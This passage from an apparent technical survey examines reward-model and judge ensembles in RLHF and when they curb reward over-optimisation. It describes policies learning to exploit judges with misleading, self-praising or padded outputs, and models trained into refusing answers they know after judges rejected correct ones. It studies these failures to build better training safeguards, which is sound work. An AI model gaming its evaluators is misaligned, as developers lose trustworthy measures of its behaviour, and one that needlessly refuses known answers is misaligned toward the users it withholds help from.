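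The same language model that supplied the preference labels also judged these comparisons, so the 79.4% shows better agreement with that model, not necessarily with people. To save resources, the team tested averaged scores with only two members, but *WARM* with two members also did better than this two-member ensemble. Another drawback of weight averaging is that it leaves a single model, so there is no disagreement between members to measure.

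### Retraining the reward model between rounds

New training data can correct an error that all members share. If half of the policy's answers have turned into lists, people can compare lists with ordinary paragraphs, and the next reward model can learn which they prefer. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this retraining. In each, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, and the team trained a new reward model and then a new policy.

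In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL distance passed about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high distances. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Training each new reward model on the preference data from all rounds so far worked best. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or weights of the models from different rounds was no better than using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, using the mean or minimum of the models' scores came close to pooling the data.

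Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was also safest. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better reward model. These policies had only 410 million parameters, and the gold model labelled every pair consistently, which human raters would not.

### Ensembles of judge models

Developers who use language models as judges can combine models from different companies. Such judges should share fewer errors than several versions of one model do, but in experiments in 2026 they still shared many.

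*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without access to the answers. Four models from different families, including the one being trained, evaluated each solution, and the reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes". This average was smoother than a single evaluator's score. With extended training, however, the reward kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K fell, so the policy over-optimised the ensemble too.

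In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) had more success with a rule for disputed outputs. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on medical questions with rubrics, and two judges rated each answer. If the ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, the program replaced the answer's reward with the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group. This made the answer's advantage zero, so it had no effect on the update.

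| Judges in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| Mean of both | 0.307 |
| Mean of both, without disputed answers | 0.347 |

The plain mean did worse than the better judge alone. Dropping the disputed answers, about 5% of the total, raised the score slightly above that judge's. A version that also gave more weight to confident ratings scored 0.364, but one of its judges was GPT-4o-mini, which also marked the HealthBench answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with known answers, the best ensemble scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

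Other developers discourage disputed outputs. *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* (Gadot, Gal and colleagues, 2025) used the mean score of several reward models as the reward, but set it to 0 when their standard deviation passed a threshold. Under GRPO, the two rules have very different effects. Suppose three undisputed outputs score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the ensemble disputes a fourth. If the fourth gets the average of 0.6, its advantage is 0 and that of the weakest undisputed output is −1.41. If it gets 0, its advantage is −1.67 and the weakest undisputed output's rises to +0.19. The policy then learns to avoid disputed text, but it also learns to produce mediocre undisputed text.

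Neither rule helps when the judges agree on a mistake. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A correct answer was supposed to earn 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, and a judge decided which answers were correct. To discourage guessing, they set each judge to accept only the 35% of answers it was most confident about.

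At this setting, the judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The training data contained only 12 such questions that the models could answer. After a judge had rejected 11 of the 12 answers, the 8-billion-parameter model was tested on questions it had never trained on, and it refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

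A majority vote of five judges did not solve the problem. It rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two trained models refused 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. In a test of four judges from different companies, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time.

Yue and Vance also found that a judge's mistakes about single answers hardly affected answers to new questions, while its mistakes about a whole kind of question spread widely. This limits how much ensembles can help, since they are best at removing isolated mistakes.

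Exploits that work on one judge can also work on another. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to write misleading outputs that also did well on the Arena-Hard benchmark, which used a different judge. The paper proposes ensembles as a possible remedy but does not test them.

### An ensemble inside a mixed reward

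In a mixed reward, an ensemble can replace the single principle model. This should make the principle component harder to exploit if the members make different mistakes. An ensemble does not help with ROUGE or the length score, which are fixed formulas that always give the same result for the same text. BERTScore can use several underlying language models, but most of them would probably fail to detect the same wrong number.

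The other components of a mixed reward can also cancel the protection an ensemble provides. With the invented ensemble scores from the start of this section, the paraphrase's penalised mean is 0.04 higher than the self-praising summary's, but its ROUGE-L score is 0.18 lower. With equal weights, the self-praising summary therefore has the higher total, 1.22 to 1.08. Using the ensemble minimum instead puts the paraphrase 0.30 ahead, which is enough to outweigh the ROUGE-L difference.

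Averaging can also reduce the principle component's influence when GRPO uses the raw sum of the reward components. If five members' scores have equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the standard deviation of their mean is about 23% smaller than that of one member. The developer would have to raise the component's weight to offset this.

Adding more judges cannot make up for a missing criterion. Five accurate judges would all give the ungrammatical keyword string full marks on the Harwick rubric, and Mahmoud and colleagues' three-model panel had a similar problem with the medical rubrics.

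In such cases, adding a different component may help more than adding another judge. Liu and colleagues tested five single judges and report answer lengths for four. Training with each of these four raised the average length from 1,610 characters to between 3,016 and 4,742. Adding a length penalty to GPT-4o-mini's score cut the average from 3,869 characters to 1,815 and raised the result on 1,000 HealthBench prompts from 0.296 to 0.314.
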